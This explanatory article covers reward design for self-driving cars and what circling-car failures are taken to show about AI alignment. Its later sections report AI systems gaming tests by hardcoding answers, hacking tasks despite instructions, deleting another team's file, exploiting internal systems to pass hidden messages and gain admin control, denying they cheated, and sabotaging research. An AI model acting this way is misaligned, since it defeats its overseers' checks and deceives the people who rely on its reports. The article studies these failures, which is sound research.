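A designer can infer weights from how people drive instead of choosing them. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the recorded drives score better than the alternatives. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues lists driving systems that learn a whole reward this way, and others that learn only the weights of hand-chosen terms. It warns that the method needs a lot of computation and varied data. *Balancing Progress and Safety* adds that the learned rewards often work poorly in new situations and are hard to explain.

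Preference comparisons require less effort from people, who choose between drives. Such comparisons were used earlier to repair a proxy, but here the algorithm fits the whole reward to them. This suits matters of style, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

Neither recordings of human driving nor comparisons between clips settle what the car should do in situations they don't cover. People on ordinary roads are nearly always going somewhere, so the distance they drive almost equals the progress they make. Recordings of their driving therefore fit a reward for distance about as well as a reward for progress. Comparing a clip of a circling car with a clip of one that arrives would distinguish the two rewards, but only if somebody thinks to include the circling car.

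### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to a reward that a designer has written down. They assume that the designer tested it in certain situations and chose it because it produced good behaviour there. The written reward is then evidence about the true one:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J)

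J is the average true return of an agent that follows the written reward in the designer's situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If two possible true rewards score all behaviour in those situations the same, the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other, even if it is identical to one of them.

Suppose a designer writes a speed reward for a narrow racetrack, where every metre the car drives is also a metre of progress. Many true rewards fit that choice equally well because they give the same score on the track, such as one point per metre driven, one per metre of progress, or two per metre of progress minus one per metre driven. Someone then puts the car in an open lot, 300 metres from the exit, for one minute.

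| Plan | Distance driven | Progress | Twice progress minus distance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Circle at 12.5 m/s | 750 | 0 | −750 | −750 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that takes the speed reward literally drives in circles, while one that considers all three rewards and picks the plan with the best worst case drives to the exit. That plan is safe because distance and progress still match on it, as they did on the track. The agent has to plan cautiously as well as be uncertain about the reward, because averaging just the first two rewards gives circling 375 points and the exit 300.

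Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's maps had dirt, grass and targets, and the test maps also had lava on 5 per cent of their squares. Agents that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while those that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings on some squares. The cautious agents went to a target that both sensors identified, much as the car in the lot heads for the exit.

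This caution makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If one of the possible rewards penalises unmarked tarmac, which the track never had, every plan that moves through the lot may look worse than parking. The agent can also infer only rewards that are among the candidates it considers. If the car's software measures speed but not progress, the agent can't infer a reward based on progress by reasoning about the designer.

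When the evidence doesn't settle which reward the designer intended, the system can ask them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between reward functions, and the system selects the questions whose answers are likely to be most informative. This method did substantially better in new environments than inferring the intended reward from a single written one.

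*Assisted Robust Reward Design* applied the approach to simulated driving. It reports tests with a simulated designer and a study with 14 robotics experts, who wrote rewards for a car merging into the left lane and revised them over four rounds. The program proposed scenes in which the possible true rewards differed most. Rewards revised on these scenes led to fewer violations on seven checks, such as colliding, stopping or leaving the road, than rewards revised on random or crowded scenes. Some of the most useful scenes showed the car narrowly avoiding a crash. These broke none of the seven checks, so a search for violations would have missed them. The experts and the researchers came from the same institution, and the driving task had only six reward terms.

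### Rewards from language and vision models

A language model can write a reward as program code from a description of the task. *LearningFlow* (2025) divides this work among several models for urban driving. One model analyses the task, because asking for a reward directly could produce an ineffective one, and a second writes the reward. After a round of training, another model revises the code using the success rate and the total for each reward term. *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024) also uses language models to write rewards, but for highways.

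This loop automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found among human designers, and it has the same weakness. The model revises the reward until the success rate improves, so the definition of success becomes the real objective. If a drive counts as successful when the car reaches the time limit without crashing, a reward that produces circling will pass. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* objects that these rewards still combine everything into one number, so they don't resolve conflicts between safety and progress.

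Such rewards have the advantage of being readable. Before training begins, a designer can calculate what the code awards for crashing halfway, staying parked or completing a lap. The language model could draft dozens of candidates, and the designer could use these calculations to discard the worst quickly.

*AED* (2025) uses rewards written by a language model to train surrounding vehicles to expose weaknesses in a driving policy. It notes that such rewards must account for who is responsible for a crash. Otherwise those vehicles could earn their reward by ramming the car under test, which would reveal little about how it drives.

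The reward can also come from a model that judges the driving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to supply a reward at every step, except when something catastrophic happens and a fixed penalty replaces it. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, each update improves the policy. But that improvement is measured by the reward, so a policy can keep improving even if the reward ranks drives wrongly.

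Its shaping reward depends only on the present state and is not a difference in potential, so a car can collect it repeatedly. If the model gives a high score to an empty stretch of road, a car that circles there earns that score at every step, as the bicycle did on every lap. The model also scores each moment separately, so it cannot detect that the car is repeating a lap.

Learned judges can still be useful. *DriveReward* improved closed-loop driving, but it imitated an existing benchmark score, so people had already decided what counted as good driving.

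### What people still have to decide

All of these methods need a person to specify that the car should reach a destination, whether by putting progress in the rulebook, maximising it under the cap, including it among the possible true rewards, or mentioning it in the description given to the language model.

People also have to decide how to trade one harm against another, and these choices affect who gets hurt. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than in the first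 case.

At the time, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argued that the rankings that concern safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, rather than from engineers.

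## What the circling car is taken to show about AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, often cite circling vehicles as evidence about much more capable systems. Some think the cases show that an optimiser pursues its objective as written, and that a better optimiser does so more effectively. Sceptics consider them ordinary bugs in simplified environments. Others dispute that the agent pursues reward at all.

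### Pursuing the objective as written

Krakovna and colleagues argue that finding a loophole counts as success for someone developing a learning algorithm, who wants it to score well on whatever objective it receives. Someone who wants the task done also needs the right objective. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the agent flipped the brick over instead. They compare this with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. Both solutions were inventive, but only Move 37 served the intended purpose, and Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

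In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen explains why more data doesn't help when the reward is wrong. A network trained on unrepresentative photographs makes mistakes in use, and training on those mistakes can correct it. More driving doesn't correct a speed reward, because every extra lap gives the agent another accurate measurement of its speed, and so more evidence that circling earns reward.

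In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of such errors. People's reward functions often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Speed is of the second kind, since passengers want it only to get somewhere sooner.

The traffic experiments partly support this argument. The larger networks blocked the on-ramp, but not every flawed reward led to hacking.

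*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connects the circling boat to reward hacking in current language models. One of its cases closely resembles the car. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a nerdy personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training amplified the habit of mentioning them until several versions of the chatbot had it. In later, more elaborate cases, coding agents have written the expected answers to tests into their programs, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

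Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they hack more often. A study by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally do hack more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found less hacking among more capable models.

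Two sets of tests from 2026 also show no simple trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models on cybersecurity tasks, 475 times each. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs. According to the report, AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on its capability.

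Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of its safety tests, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. In one, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The December 2026 results varied enormously:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
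|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to dismiss this way.

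The low rates do not refute the argument about better optimisers, which concerns what happens when optimisation improves and the reward stays the same. Developers change the training tasks, the graders and much else between models, so a low rate may mean that a developer closed loopholes or trained the model not to use them. The results do count against the cruder claim that models inevitably cheat more as they become more capable.

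### Ordinary bugs in toy settings

Krakovna and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such examples may seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world. There is a good case for this view. The builders of the small robots noticed the odd driving by watching, then changed a penalty or repaired the training method. Nobody was hurt, and engineers routinely find worse bugs in ordinary software. A company that did even basic testing would be very unlikely to release a car that drove in circles.

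Some evidence about current AI agents supports the same conclusion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived people. In five of these cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

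Most reported incidents also do little damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and rates 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted and rated them, and only 6 per cent concern reward hacking. They also leave out anything users didn't notice.

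That omission matters because a circling car is about the easiest failure to notice. Other faults in driving rewards have been much harder to see. For example, watching a trained car drive well would not reveal that its reward ranks a crash above staying parked.

Sometimes the agent's reward depends directly on what the observer sees. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it, and watching more carefully from the same angle would not have helped.

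Cheating by language-model agents can be harder still to detect. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or on another language model as a judge, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

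A narrow road prevents a car from circling, but unwanted behavior can be harder to prevent in an agent with access to a computer network, because it usually has other routes to try. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access and fixed the weaknesses, but within days they had found another way to communicate through the same system.

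The sceptics are right about the small robots, and probably about the harm done by most incidents so far. But their argument doesn't extend well to systems in general, because testing protects people only from failures it can reveal, and monitoring helps only if someone is using it.

### Does the car want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that saying the car circles because it wants reward confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained agent is trying to do. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He doubts that training will usually produce such an agent. Reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, but this need not make the agent pursue reward itself.

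Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever helped the robot to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. If the robot has come to care about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might train the robot to care about pressing buttons instead.

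One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the same training favours seeking reward, the goal or red objects. The amount of reward the agent collects can't show which of these it learned to seek.

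So training may have given the circling car only a habit of holding the wheel to one side. To help tell this habit apart from a goal of going fast, someone could turn off further training and put the car on a long, empty runway, where it could drive faster in a straight line than in a circle. A car that sought speed should drive down the runway, if it was competent enough, while one with a turning habit would keep turning. The single line about the Udacity car includes no such test.

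The drivebot and the bicycle look more like cases of habit, since both passed up behaviour that would have earned more reward. But an agent that was trying to maximise reward and was bad at it might have done the same, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Turner also advises designers to ask what behaviour a reward will train, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. Maximising speed without restriction would be a terrible goal for a car, but on that narrow lane Wayve's speed reward could strengthen little except lane-following.

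Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. This excludes several of the vehicles, since the bicycle and the drivebot chose actions by their estimated returns and the cartwheeling half-cheetah planned its movements with a learned model. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward is optimising reward in a straightforward sense. Branwen has disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum.

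The best experimental challenge comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and the developer preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

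Suppose the first copy uses the style the grader supposedly likes in 80 per cent of its programs, while the second, which has read that the grader dislikes that style, uses it in 30 per cent. The difference is 50 percentage points, and it is positive because the model follows the grader. It would be negative for a model that followed the developer. Comparing two copies also rules out the simpler explanation that merely reading about a style makes a model more likely to use it.

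The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate example, a late version of a model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data describing a grader that rewarded even ones.

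These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. They don't fully refute Turner, because Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. Language models also learn about graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed that case. A steering network that starts with random settings has no concept of a grader to build on, so Turner's account seems to describe the car better than it describes o3.

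### Where the comparison with the car breaks down

The circling car is a good comparison for a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and learns to write the expected answers into its program. Passing tests stands in for working software, much as speed stands in for arriving. A designer can check both rewards by comparing what the agent earns for the shortcut with what it earns for doing the job properly.

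The circling car is a weaker comparison for an agent that cheats on an unfamiliar test. The car exploits the same reward that trained it, whereas Gray Swan's scenarios measure what models do after training. A high rate of cheating there may reflect a habit learned elsewhere, an attempt to satisfy an imagined grader, or something else. The designer can't find the cause by checking the formula for one reward.

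The car also receives no instructions, whereas a language model can understand a request and still act against it. Rogero cites 2025 tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which a model hacked a task 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt and just as often when asked not to cheat. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it hacked the task 95 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues' complaint that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent is harder to defend when the agent has been told not to cheat.

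Finally, a car that learns to circle has no reason to become worse in unrelated ways. Anthropic trained a language model on real coding tasks after giving it hints about how to cheat on them. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that when the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this other misbehavior, even though it still learned to cheat. Rogero cautions that this method has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works. The method couldn't be applied to the car, because its steering network can't be told whether circling is allowed.
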